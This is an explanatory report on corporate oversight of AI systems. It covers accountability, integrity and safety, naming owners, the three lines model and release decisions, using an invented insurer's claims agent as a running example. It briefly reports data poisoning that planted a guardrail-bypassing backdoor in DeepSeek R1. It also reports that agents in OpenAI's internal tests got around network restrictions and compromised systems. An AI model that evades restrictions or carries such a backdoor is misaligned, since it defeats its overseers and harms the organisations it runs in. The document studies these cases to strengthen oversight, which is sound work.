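# Accountability, integrity and safety in the oversight of company AI systems

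## What the three principles mean for a company that runs AI

Oversight of company AI systems means checking the AI that a company builds, buys or runs, and correcting or stopping it when something goes wrong. It involves people (the manager responsible for a system, an auditor, a board member), powers (to refuse a release, to switch a system off) and procedures (tests, approvals, logs). Oversight has three aims. Accountability means that a known person or body has to explain what a system did and may face consequences for it. Integrity means that the running system is the one the company approved, and that what the company says about its AI is true. Safety means that the risk of serious harm stays at a level the company has justified.

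Grouping accountability, integrity and safety together is useful, but the grouping has no official standing, and the major lists of principles choose and name theirs differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 countries, lists ten principles on its *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* page. One is accountability, and another combines safety with robustness and security. The European Union's list has seven requirements. On the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* page, technical robustness and safety is second and accountability is last. Neither list has integrity as a heading. The full EU checklist, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), uses the word in other senses, for the quality of data and for a person's right to physical and mental integrity.

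Organisations that use the same words may not mean the same things by them. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) compared 13 AI documents from the EU, the OECD, the United Nations and similar bodies. They coded six by hand and found 75 distinct concepts, of which only 18 appeared in all six. They also found that accountability, a core principle for the EU's expert group in 2018, is less prominent in later EU texts, which emphasise compliance and enforcement.

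### The same model inside two companies

A company AI system is a model together with the software, data, instructions and permissions around it. Two companies can therefore run the same model but be accountable for quite different systems. For example, one might develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), while the other is an insurer that buys an agent (an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps) to handle claims.

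The US insurer Travelers provides a real case close to this pairing. In February, Travelers (2026) announced that a voice assistant developed with OpenAI's models would take calls from customers filing car damage claims. The assistant answers questions about the policy, gathers details and submits the claim. By June, according to OpenAI (2026), it had expanded from eight states to the whole country, and 85 to 90 per cent of the customers who used it were completing their claim through it. Travelers built the assistant itself and bought only the model, whereas a smaller insurer might buy the entire agent. The completion figure comes from a vendor's customer story and measures how many callers finished the process, not how many claims the assistant recorded correctly.

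The developer's system consists of the model, the filters around it, the servers that deliver it and the developer's internal uses of the model. The insurer's system adds policy documents, instructions and permission to write to the claims database. If someone at the insurer loads last year's policy wording, callers get wrong answers and nobody at the developer can see the mistake. If the developer retrains the model, the claims agent may start to behave differently even though nobody at the insurer has changed it.

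*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for applications of large language models, says that accountability most often breaks down in practice between the company that deploys a model and the model's provider. The company can give orders to its own staff but has no authority over the provider. It can choose another model, negotiate the contract, or rely on whatever duties regulators place on the provider. The review's claim is a judgement rather than a measured rate. It scored only 28 of the studies as high quality and found that most of the rest were conceptual or simulated.

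Insurance supervisors hold insurers responsible for the AI they use, even when it comes from an outside vendor. In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a model bulletin, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023). ThinkAdvisor (2023) reported that the regulators expect insurers to make sure their AI treats customers fairly even when outside vendors manage it. In Europe, the insurance supervisor EIOPA (2025) published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. According to a summary by the European actuaries' association AAE (2025), the opinion says that insurers remain responsible for AI systems whether they develop them or source them from outside.

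### What it takes to be accountable

Much of the writing on AI accountability takes its definition from Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he examined whether the institutions of the European Union were accountable. He found that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", so he proposed a definition narrow enough to check. Under his definition, a person or organisation (the actor) is accountable when it must explain and defend what it did to a particular person or body (the forum). The forum can question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

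For a company, the definition has five parts: who answers, to whom, for what, by what standard, and with what consequence. Suppose the claims agent has been wrongly telling callers that their policy excludes hail damage. The head of motor claims, who owns the system, answers to a risk committee inside the company, and the company answers to the state regulator. Both answer for the decision to let the agent handle policy questions and for the checks that did or did not follow. The standard is the error rate the company accepted when it approved the agent, together with insurance law. Consequences might include withdrawing the agent, reopening claims, a lost bonus or a fine.

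Bovens leaves the standard largely to the forum; for example, a court applies statutes and a professional body applies its code. Chaturvedi and colleagues list the standard as a separate element, which seems the better choice for AI because nobody can judge whether a claims agent "worked properly" until somebody has written down what "properly" means.

The OECD and EU wordings cover some of the five parts better than others.

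| Part | Bovens | OECD | *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | An official or an organisation | Organisations and individuals that develop, deploy or operate AI | Whoever acts; the list asks for mechanisms that ensure responsibility for development, deployment and use |
| To whom | A specific forum | No forum named, though records must allow "responses to inquiry" | Internal and external auditors and other third parties |
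| For what | Conduct | The proper functioning of AI systems and respect for the other principles | Actions and their consequences, with the aims and reasons behind them |
| By what standard | The forum's own: legal, professional, financial and so on | The other OECD principles, according to role, context and the state of the art | The other six requirements, with documented reasons for any trade-off |
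| With what consequence | Formal or informal, from a fine to a ruined reputation | Action to ensure a better outcome in future; liability is a separate concept | Redress for people harmed; legal consequences in some cases only |

The OECD wording does not specify a forum. A company could keep excellent records of every dataset and decision, as the principle recommends, and disclose them without any specific body having to scrutinise them. Bovens would call that transparency, which he regards as a precondition of accountability and not an instance of it. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) similarly distinguishes transparency, which lets people see for themselves how a system works, from accountability, which obliges someone to explain it. The EU list does better on the forum, since it names auditors and calls for redress, but it is weaker on the actor. Its questions are addressed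 to an organisation as a whole, so a company could answer yes to nearly all of them without being able to name the person responsible for a given system.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that without the possibility of a sanction, the actor is only providing information and is free to stop. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because some effective forums have no power to punish. For example, an ombudsman or audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Similarly, a company's internal auditors cannot dismiss a manager, but they report to a board that can have the manager dismissed.

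Large organisations also pose what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a decision, and so many have moved on by the time it fails, that an outsider cannot tell whom to question. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, start at the top and let blame pass down the hierarchy, hold every member responsible for everything, or judge each individual on their own contribution. Regulators mostly take the first approach with companies because it saves them from having to work out who did what. That approach is useless inside the company, which has to discipline particular people, and this is the practical reason for naming an owner for each system before anything goes wrong.

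For a company's purposes, the actor who is held accountable has to be a person or the company, rather than the AI itself. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a similar test to AI directly and finds that too often people cannot question it, discuss its answers with it, or sanction it. Today's models can at least produce an explanation on request, but it is harder to see how a model could be sanctioned, since it has no salary, licence or career to lose.

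### Two kinds of integrity

Information security has long rested on three properties: confidentiality, which keeps information secret; integrity, which keeps data authentic and uncorrupted; and availability, which keeps systems running. *AI Integrity*, by the policy institute IAPS, extends integrity to AI. It defines a system as having integrity when it is free of secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. Attackers can undermine that integrity by sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, or by subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker.

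System integrity can fail even when nobody at the company lies or breaks its rules. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the model ended up with a backdoor that let users get past its safety guardrails. The researcher worked alone and had no access to DeepSeek's computers.

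Integrity of conduct is the older, everyday sense of the word. A company has it when its records and statements about its AI are true and its practice matches its stated rules. It too can fail on its own. For example, the insurer might tell customers and its regulator that a trained employee reviews every claim the agent marks for refusal. But in the busy season, the reviewers approve refusals in batches without opening the files, and the log records each one as a completed review. Every technical check would find the system in order, because the agent runs exactly as approved and no one has tampered with it.

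When a company buys its AI, the provider can authorise a change that the company has not. A provider may update a model with full internal approval, while the insurer using it may never have tested the new version. The agent on the insurer's phone lines is then no longer the system its managers approved. The insurer has lost system integrity in the sense that matters to it, even though no attacker was involved.

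### Safety and compliance with the law

The definition of safety given above necessarily allows for some risk. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a formal result showing that a language model whose confidence matches its training data must state falsehoods at some minimum rate, which depends on the share of facts that occur only once in that data. Companies can reduce such errors, for instance by making the model draw its answers from approved documents, but they should expect some to remain. They can also state how much risk of serious harm they accept from misuse, error or unintended behaviour, and give reasons that someone else can examine. The developer's reasons will concern what large numbers of strangers might do with its model, while the insurer's will concern callers in distress, private medical details and claims wrongly turned away.

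Legal compliance is a different test. US regulators, including the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), remind insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with insurance law, including the rules on unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. An AI claims agent could satisfy all those rules and still advise a caller with a leaking fuel tank to drive the car home. Conversely, an insurer that cannot produce the documents its regulator requests is in legal trouble even if its agent has never harmed anyone.

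Compliance can also fall short of safety because providers and deployers keep changing models, instructions and source documents after an inspection. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. Compliance gives a company a minimum to meet and some evidence of care, and it may come close to what safety requires for ordinary uses with well-understood risks. The gap is larger for frontier models because new capabilities tend to arrive before the rules that would govern them.

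### How the three depend on each other, and where they clash

A safe system will not reliably stay safe if nobody is accountable for it. Suppose the claims agent performs well for a year, then the manager who championed it leaves and no one takes over. Later, the provider updates the model, or a storm brings in a kind of claim the agent has never handled. Error rates climb. Several people can see part of the problem, but it is no one's job to combine what they know and stop the agent.

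Naming an owner does not help if the records are false. An owner who relies on a test report that omits the failures can explain the release decision to the board fully and sincerely, but the board will still judge it on a false account of the testing. Tampering has a similar effect. Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that no one can properly account for an output that an adversary may have induced. This is their own argument, not a finding from the studies they reviewed, but it is hard to see how an owner could vouch for a system that someone else partly controls.

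Integrity preserves whatever the company approved, including its mistakes. If the approved design closes a claim after three unanswered calls, an unaltered agent will close the claims of people who could not answer because they were in hospital. Protection against tampering would also make the design harder to change quickly.

The aims also conflict, most plainly over disclosure. Suppose a developer finds a prompt that bypasses its model's safeguards. Customers and the public have a good claim to know, since they bear the risk. But publishing the details would give the method to anyone who wants to use it, and some of the same information would help a competitor copy the product. Chaturvedi and colleagues count this among five tensions that none of the laws and standards they surveyed resolves. They suggest keeping internal and external disclosures separate, and the EU checklist likewise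 says that a system can be open to audit without its owner publishing business secrets. So the developer might give an outside assessor the full finding, customers a warning and a date for the fix, and the public a summary later. This seems right, but the public then has to trust the assessor, and the developer can cite security to withhold results that are merely embarrassing. Someone other than the team with the embarrassing result should therefore decide what stays confidential.

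A second conflict is over speed. According to OpenAI's account of the Travelers assistant, a catastrophe can produce more than 100,000 claims within days. People would need more than 16,000 hours to review that many claims at ten minutes each, and the insurer would lose most of the benefit it bought the assistant for. The EU checklist has a sensible rule for such cases: other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and the stricter governance it needs.

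### The parts of oversight in the order a system meets them

Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, applied mainly after the fact. Oversight is wider because it also includes powers a company uses beforehand. For the insurer's claims agent, oversight would begin before the purchase, when the company names an owner. Other staff set the rules and challenge the owner's judgement, and internal auditors check both the owner and those staff. Practitioners call this division of work the three lines.

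The owner then gives test results and a statement of the remaining risks to someone with the authority to refuse release, who decides whether the agent may talk to customers and on what conditions. A developer that uses a new model internally before selling it faces this decision twice. Once the agent is live, change control is supposed to ensure that the approved version is the version that answers calls and that a provider's updates are tested before they go live. Staff supervise the agent, take calls it cannot handle, and switch it off if they must.

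All of this leaves records, and the later checks can be no more reliable than those records. An employee who knows that a log is false needs a safe way to report it. Internal auditors, and sometimes outside assessors, test whether the controls work in practice, and the board receives their findings along with the owner's account. Regulators, courts and customers provide the last checks, usually after something has gone wrong. If any of these checks produces a serious finding, the company should return the agent to the release decision. The agent should go live again only after remediation, which means fixing the problem and proving that the fix works.

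## Who answers for an AI system inside a company

To name an owner for each of its AI systems, a company first needs an inventory of every system it builds, buys or runs. Banks already keep such inventories for their statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes them as common industry practice and says that an effective one holds enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

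The insurer's entry for its claims agent might give the agent's purpose, the vendor, the model and its version, the documents it reads, the databases it can write to, the people its mistakes would affect, the date and conditions of its last approval, and its owner. Each entry should describe a system rather than a model. If the insurer also uses the same model to draft marketing emails, that use needs a separate entry because its risks and owner are different. Naming the model in both entries helps the insurer see that one update from the provider will affect two departments.

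Inventories tend to miss systems that nobody bought as AI. A software supplier may switch on an AI feature in a routine update, or an employee may build an agent in an afternoon. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, in which organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in governing their AI agents but actively monitored only 47.1 per cent of them. The gap does not show overconfidence, because the two percentages measure different things, and a security vendor has an interest in the result. Still, a company is unlikely to have a good list of agents that it does not monitor. A practical remedy is to require every agent to have an inventory entry and an owner before it gets access to systems such as the claims database.

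The owner should be someone who decides what the system is for and can pay to fix it. For the claims agent, that is the head of motor claims. The engineer who configured the agent may understand it better but cannot change the refusal rules, hire more claims staff or give up some of the savings.

According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, companies routinely deploy language models without naming who is accountable for them. One reason may be that it is hard to find anyone who will accept the job. Some professionals interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) described departments that did not want responsibility for AI compliance, especially for keeping up the paperwork, and thought another department should take it. Some organisations had set up steering committees with members from several departments. A committee can decide which department takes a system, but it makes a poor owner.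 *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the owner of a decision has to be a person with defined authority, whom others can later ask to explain it. People change jobs, so the inventory should record both the person and the post, and ownership should pass to the owner's manager whenever the post is empty.

### Who may approve, change, pause or retire a system

An owner also needs to know which decisions are theirs to make. The most important are whether to approve, change, pause or retire the system.

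The owner usually wants the system to go live, so someone more senior should approve the launch. The owner can make small changes alone, but large ones should go back to the approver. People tend to see the changes they want as small, so the company has to write down in advance what counts as large, for example a new model version, a new type of claim or permission to make payments.

Pausing should be much easier than approving. A supervisor who stops the claims agent by mistake makes callers wait longer for a human, but an agent that is wrong and left running may mishandle hundreds of claims in a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to stop the factory without fear of punishment. Restarting should not be as easy as pausing, because whoever restarts the agent is in effect approving it again. The owner can still decide when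 to retire the agent, but should first ask the lawyers which records to keep and consult the staff who will inherit the open claims.

Companies do not always give the person in charge these powers. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites a 2026 report by the compliance assessor Schellman, which found that 42 per cent of organisations give authority over AI to a single role, typically the chief information officer. That person often lacks the power to halt a deployment.

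The people whom the owner must consult should have a deadline, and they should not be able to veto a decision unless the company has given them that power. The owner should answer written objections in writing. Many companies record these roles in a RACI matrix, a table that shows for each task who is responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted beforehand and informed afterwards.

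*HADA* (2025), a proposed architecture for keeping AI agents' decisions in line with an organisation's aims, includes such a matrix for bank loans. Business managers keep ownership of strategy, data scientists hold technical responsibility, and automated services issue and log the loan decisions. For each loan decision, the matrix separates the role that does the work from the role that is accountable, which is essential for AI because software cannot be held accountable for the work it does. *HADA* presents the matrix as an example and notes that the roles and their assignments depend on the organisation.

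### The three lines, and the jobs that fill them

Most large banks and many other listed companies use the three lines model to check the people who take decisions. The lines are the business itself, the staff who set rules for the business and challenge it, and internal auditors, who are independent of management and report to the board. A table of decisions does not show who does this checking.

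A 2023 adaptation of the model to AI companies assigns specific jobs to each line. In the first line, responsibility starts with the manager of an individual AI product at a large technology company, or the research lead of a project at a smaller laboratory. It passes up through the managers of broader product or research areas to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Two executives could share responsibility at the top, but each might then leave a difficult risk to the other.

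The second line consists mainly of the risk management team, under a chief risk officer, and the legal and compliance team, under a chief legal or compliance officer. Lawyers count as second line only while they advise. If they run compliance, they are managing the risk themselves and belong in the first line. The adaptation advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because those teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A safety team that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is also building part of the product, so it would be judging its own work if it assessed whether the refusals were good enough.

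The third line is the internal audit team under a chief audit executive. In 2023, most large technology companies had such a team but often neglected the risks that AI poses to society, so they needed to teach their auditors about AI. Smaller laboratories usually had no internal auditors and needed to hire some.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code for model developers, divides the work similarly. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers the most capable models, sets out four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. There are four rather than three because the Code includes the board's role alongside the three lines. The insurer does not develop such a model, so the Code does not apply to it, but the same division suits it.

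| EU Code | Three lines | At a developer | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The board, above the lines | Risk or audit committee of the board | Risk committee of the board |
| Ownership | First line | Head of research or head of product, then the managers below them | Chief operating officer, then the head of motor claims |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | Chief risk officer, or a vice president for the safety framework | Chief risk officer, with the model risk and compliance teams |
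| Assurance | Third line | Chief audit executive or head of internal audit, with outside assessors as appropriate | Head of internal audit |

The Code is stricter than the basic model on one point. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce the risk. Developers must also give each role adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a risk team cannot check a claim about a frontier model if it has to ask the research team for machines to run the test. Smaller companies can meet the Code with fewer people, for example by giving oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

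The case for the three lines model rests mostly on plausibility. By 2023 nobody had published a rigorous study of whether it reduces risk in any industry. The model was popular among banks before several scandals that it failed to prevent, although poor implementation may explain those failures. Critics also point out that second-line staff may see only what first-line staff choose to show them. The model is a sensible way to find gaps and duplicated work, but companies still have to find out whether the people in each line are doing useful work.

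### Effective challenge

Bank regulators say the second line should provide "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need enough knowledge to find a problem, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

An analyst in the insurer's model risk team, for example, might review the claims agent before launch. She has the expertise if she notices that the test calls all date from dry months and include almost no hail damage. She has the independence if her bonus does not depend on the launch date. She has the influence if the launch waits until the head of motor claims has run the missing test or explained in writing why it is unnecessary. Without influence, she would report the lack of hail claims accurately,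 but the agent would still launch without the test or an explanation.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the model-risk guidance they had used since 2011. The new guidance keeps effective challenge, but its scope is limited. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor management of model risk. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. KPMG (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information on AI models, including those two kinds.

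The claims agent therefore falls outside the guidance, both because the insurer is not a bank and because the agent is generative. The insurer can still borrow the idea, since the three conditions don't depend on the type of model. Language models are harder to test than credit scores, so expertise is scarcer, but the other two conditions are just as necessary. The Federal Reserve also says that the quality of validation depends more on its rigour and effectiveness than on the validators' place in the organisation. That is a useful corrective to the three lines, because a separate department can approve everything it reviews, and a stubborn colleague in the same team can sometimes stop a bad launch.

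### A responsibility table for the claims agent

The table below applies these ideas to the insurer. The example is invented, and another company might reasonably assign the jobs differently. In this example, the insurer buys the whole agent from a vendor, and the agent can recommend a refusal but an employee has to sign it. Each decision has exactly one accountable person.

| Decision | Accountable | Does the work | Consulted first | Informed |
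|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the agent into use, or extend it to new types of claim | Chief operating officer | Head of motor claims prepares the case | Chief risk officer, legal | Risk committee |
| Set the refusal rules and the highest acceptable error rate | Head of motor claims | Claims policy team | Model risk team, legal | Claims staff |
| Change instructions or policy documents | Head of motor claims | Claims systems team | Model risk team | Vendor |
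| Accept a new model version from the vendor | Chief operating officer | Claims systems team tests it | Model risk team | Head of internal audit |
| Pause the agent | Head of motor claims | Any claims supervisor or engineer on duty | Nobody | Chief risk officer, vendor |
| Restart it after a pause | Chief operating officer | Head of motor claims shows that the fix works | Chief risk officer | Risk committee |
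| Refuse a claim | Claims review manager | Agent recommends, adjuster reads the file and signs | Coverage lawyer, if the wording is unclear | Customer, with reasons |
| Choose the vendor and agree the contract | Chief information officer | Purchasing team | Head of motor claims, legal, security | Risk committee |
| Retire the agent | Head of motor claims | Claims systems team | Legal, claims staff | Vendor, risk committee |

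Internal auditors are not accountable for any of these decisions, because they could not independently check their own decisions. The chief risk officer is also only consulted. But if the chief operating officer overrules a written objection from the chief risk officer, both should have to take the disagreement to the risk committee.

Suppose hail dents a customer's car in May. The agent tells her that her policy excludes hail and recommends refusing her claim. An adjuster signs that refusal along with forty others before lunch. When the customer complains, someone reads her policy and finds that it covers hail.

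The head of motor claims should reopen the claim first, then pause the agent's handling of hail damage and search for other customers who got the same answer. None of this has to wait for an explanation. Customers should not go without their money while the insurer and the vendor argue about whose fault it was.

Investigators then work back through the table. If the claims systems team loaded last year's policy wording, the head of motor claims answers for a change that went live without a proper check. If the new wording was in place but a new model version misread it, the investigators check whether the chief operating officer accepted that version on the basis of adequate tests. If the agent's error rate was within the limit the insurer had agreed to tolerate, nobody broke a rule, and the head of motor claims has to defend the limit.

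The review should have caught the agent's error, whatever caused it. The claims review manager answers for that failure, and the adjuster may not be mainly at fault. If the manager allowed ninety seconds per file, no adjuster could have read the policy. Chaturvedi and colleagues complain that many accounts of human oversight do not specify who reviews an output, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule it. The insurer's table specifies who reviews. The manager still has to give adjusters the full policy and time to read it, and let them disagree with the agent without falling behind on a target.

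#### What falls to the vendor

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish four groups involved with a language model: providers, who supply the model; integrators, who build the application around it; deployers, who put it into use; and overseers. Travelers, which built its own claims assistant on OpenAI's models, is both integrator and deployer. The insurer in this example is only the deployer. Its vendor is the integrator and may buy the model from a third company.

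Some industry interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* were certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable, whoever had built the parts. Others thought development was too fragmented for a clear answer. For the hail claim, it helps to separate the duty to the customer from the duty to fix the fault. The insurer owes the customer a correct decision and answers to the regulator for it, as insurance supervisors have made clear. The vendor owes the insurer whatever the contract promises. The contract should include notice before any change to the model, the option to stay on the old version while the insurer tests the new one, logs of what the agent read and said, help with investigations, and a share of the cost when the vendor's defect caused the loss.

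If the vendor changed the model without notice, the insurer pays the customer and then claims against the vendor. The chief information officer also has to explain any gap in the contract. But a contract will not give the insurer a full view of the system. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expects banks to understand a purchased model and check its results against real outcomes. The insurer can likewise check its agent by having staff decide a sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendations, then comparing their decisions with the agent's.

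### Many hands, and owners without power

An investigator could find what went wrong with the hail claim, but some harms have no single cause. Suppose that the error limit is a little generous, the policy documents are updated a week late, and the reviewers are slightly rushed. Each decision might be defensible alone, but together they might produce a run of wrongful refusals. Bovens described this as the problem of many hands. A table with one name in each row might seem to hide the problem by implying that every harm can be traced to one person.

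One answer is that the owner's job includes dealing with the three weaknesses in combination. The head of motor claims may not have caused any of them, but nobody else can see all three at once, and the insurer pays an owner largely to notice them. Blame should still depend on what the owner could have known. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a record be made before every consequential decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who is deciding and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. A later review would judge the quality of the decision, and people could use the record to defend a reasonable one that turned out badly. They warn that judging people by outcomes alone creates bad incentives, as when a surgeon keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients. An owner judged that way might refuse to run any useful system, or might stop looking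 for errors.

A named owner can also become a scapegoat. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied workers in three domains and found that their needs depended on whether an AI system assisted their decisions, made decisions they had to explain, or directed their work. In the second arrangement, workers had to justify the system's consequential decisions to customers but had no authority to change them.

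The same can happen higher up, where a head of motor claims who cannot pause the agent, see the vendor's logs or pay for more reviewers is an owner in name only. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies and finds that practitioners are more aware of responsible AI than they used to be but often lack the training and organisational support to carry it out. It also reports calls for explicit ownership, decision authority and routes for escalating concerns. The studies provide good evidence of what practitioners experience but weak evidence of what works, because 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Most participants were from the United States and Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia.

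Companies should match an AI system owner's powers to the owner's duties before anyone accepts the job. A prospective owner should be able to ask for a budget, access to the records and the right to pause the system, and to decline the job without them. If the owner later asks for more reviewers and the chief operating officer refuses, the company should record the refusal, and the chief operating officer should answer for the consequences of understaffing. Owners will sometimes abuse this by sending a stream of defensive requests upwards, but that is better than having the most junior person with a title take the blame.

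### Could more governance mean less control?

A more radical objection is that the oversight apparatus might make things worse. In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, Frimpong (2026) suggests that as AI becomes more complex and regulation grows, companies may become more visibly governed while losing effective control of their systems. He describes four mechanisms. Authority fragments across legal, risk, ethics, security and audit teams. Companies add symbolic structures, such as advisory committees that cannot veto anything. Control shifts to vendors while the company remains accountable. He calls the fourth mechanism authority paralysis.

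At the insurer, for example, a supervisor might hear the agent give a wrong answer about hail and write to the compliance, model risk and vendor teams because she is unsure whose problem it is. Each team might then wait for the others while the agent keeps taking calls. If those teams hadn't existed, she might simply have switched the agent off.

But Frimpong presents this as a hypothesis. The paper is conceptual and tests nothing. It doesn't claim that inversion happens in every company, and it offers its propositions to guide later research. One proposition is that companies under more regulatory pressure have more formal structures but less concentrated authority over decisions. As written, the EU Code looks like a counterexample, because it asks developers to assign ownership to particular executives and managers. A rule that requires a named owner should concentrate authority, even though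 one that requires another committee may well spread it. So the hypothesis is more convincing about badly designed oversight than about oversight in general.

The responsibility table is partly meant to prevent fragmentation. Several teams can advise on a decision, but one person makes it, and nobody has to be consulted before a pause. The insurer could also test for inversion by running an unannounced drill, measuring the time between the first warning and the pause, and repeating the drill after adding a new committee or approval step. If the time increases and the addition has caught no errors, the insurer should abolish it.

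### Committees that change nothing

Oversight bodies can also exist for years without affecting any decision. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concludes that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where a company has established responsible AI practices. He distinguishes this "ethics suppression" from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show. A company might sincerely set up a review board, then give it too little time or only an advisory role once a rival launches a product.

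The evidence is suggestive but limited. The study relies on company governance documents, public statements and reports of controversies, which reveal resignations and public disputes much better than they reveal a private meeting in which a reviewer persuaded a team to delay. The same author also put forward the inversion hypothesis, so the two papers do not independently support each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) adds separate evidence from 12 developers' safety frameworks, which are published policies on the dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. Only three provide for a board-level committee to oversee risk. In most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without enough challenge or oversight from the board. Developers may have checks that their frameworks do not mention, so these findings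 may understate the oversight that exists.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. They consider this more informative than counting how many times anyone stopped a system, because a good challenge often works before anyone needs to stop the system. If the insurer's risk committee has reviewed thirty proposals and changed none of them, someone should ask whether its reviews serve a purpose.

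A low count may mean that teams expect a tough review and fix their proposals in advance, in which case a committee that appears idle is doing its job well. A high count can also mislead, if the committee mainly asks for cosmetic edits. The insurer could distinguish these cases by asking teams what they changed before they submitted, or by giving the committee a test proposal with a serious flaw, such as a launch plan with no hail claims in its test data. If the committee approves that plan, the insurer has no grounds to credit it with deterring bad proposals. Records of dissent need the same scrutiny. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company can log a real objection after the decision, when it can no longer make a difference, so that the file shows someone listened.

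### When agents act faster than reviewers

The three lines were developed for organisations in which people made the decisions and other people had time to check them. *Governing at Machine Speed* argues that this arrangement does not work for AI agents. It cites a case documented by the security company CrowdStrike in which an intruder moved from one computer to another inside a network in 27 seconds. A person cannot notice a problem, evaluate it, escalate it and act in that time. The paper calls this an architectural impossibility that tuning cannot fix.

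No risk officer can approve every sentence an AI claims agent says to a caller, and if a company says one does, the approval is a formality. But people can decide in advance what the agent may do and what will stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which automatically halt trading when prices move past a level set in calmer times. They also want a named person to answer for agents' standing instructions, because an agent may keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

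The three lines can be rearranged around such limits. The head of motor claims might require the agent to stop recommending refusals if they exceed twice the normal daily rate, and software would enforce the limit within seconds. The model risk team would challenge the number beforehand, perhaps pointing out that a hailstorm could legitimately double the refusal rate by bringing in many unusual claims. Internal auditors would deliberately trigger the limit to check whether the agent stops. People can do all three jobs at their own speed because software does the part that has to happen quickly.

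But automatic limits only cover dangers that someone thought of. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Because the delay lasted weeks, faster reactions would hardly have helped. The company needed someone with the time and authority to investigate a strange signal before it matched any known type of problem.

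Frequent changes to an AI system can be harder to manage than the speed at which it acts. If the vendor sends the insurer a new model every month and the model risk team needs six weeks to test one, the team falls further behind with each release and will eventually approve versions it has not properly examined. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI developers publish how long they take to build and how long they take to check. The insurer could track the same two figures internally. When checking takes longer than building, it can hire more testers, automate some of the tests, skip versions or give the agent less to do. The chief operating officer, who answers for accepting new versions, would have to choose among these options and could not blame the reviewers for being slow.

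## Deciding whether a system may be released or used inside the company

At the insurer, the chief operating officer decides whether the claims agent may be used and on what conditions. At a developer, a few senior people make this decision for a model that millions of people outside the company may use. The evidence is always incomplete at that point, so a good decision depends heavily on what the decision-makers see and who can object.

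### What goes into the decision

The file should start with the intended use, because nobody can test a system properly without knowing what it is for. The insurer might write that the agent will answer policy questions and recommend decisions on car damage claims of up to $5,000, in English, in eight states. Using the agent for injury claims would then require a new decision.

The company places the system in a risk tier based partly on its intended use, and the tier determines how much evidence the company requires. The insurer could base its tiers on how much a mistake would harm a customer. Drafting marketing emails would go in the bottom tier, answering questions about cover in the middle tier, and recommending refusals in the top tier.

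Developers base their tiers on what a model could do or help someone do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model gives about as much help as public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A tier 2 model lets small organisations attack on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. These tiers concern harm that most companies never have to consider, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in losses.

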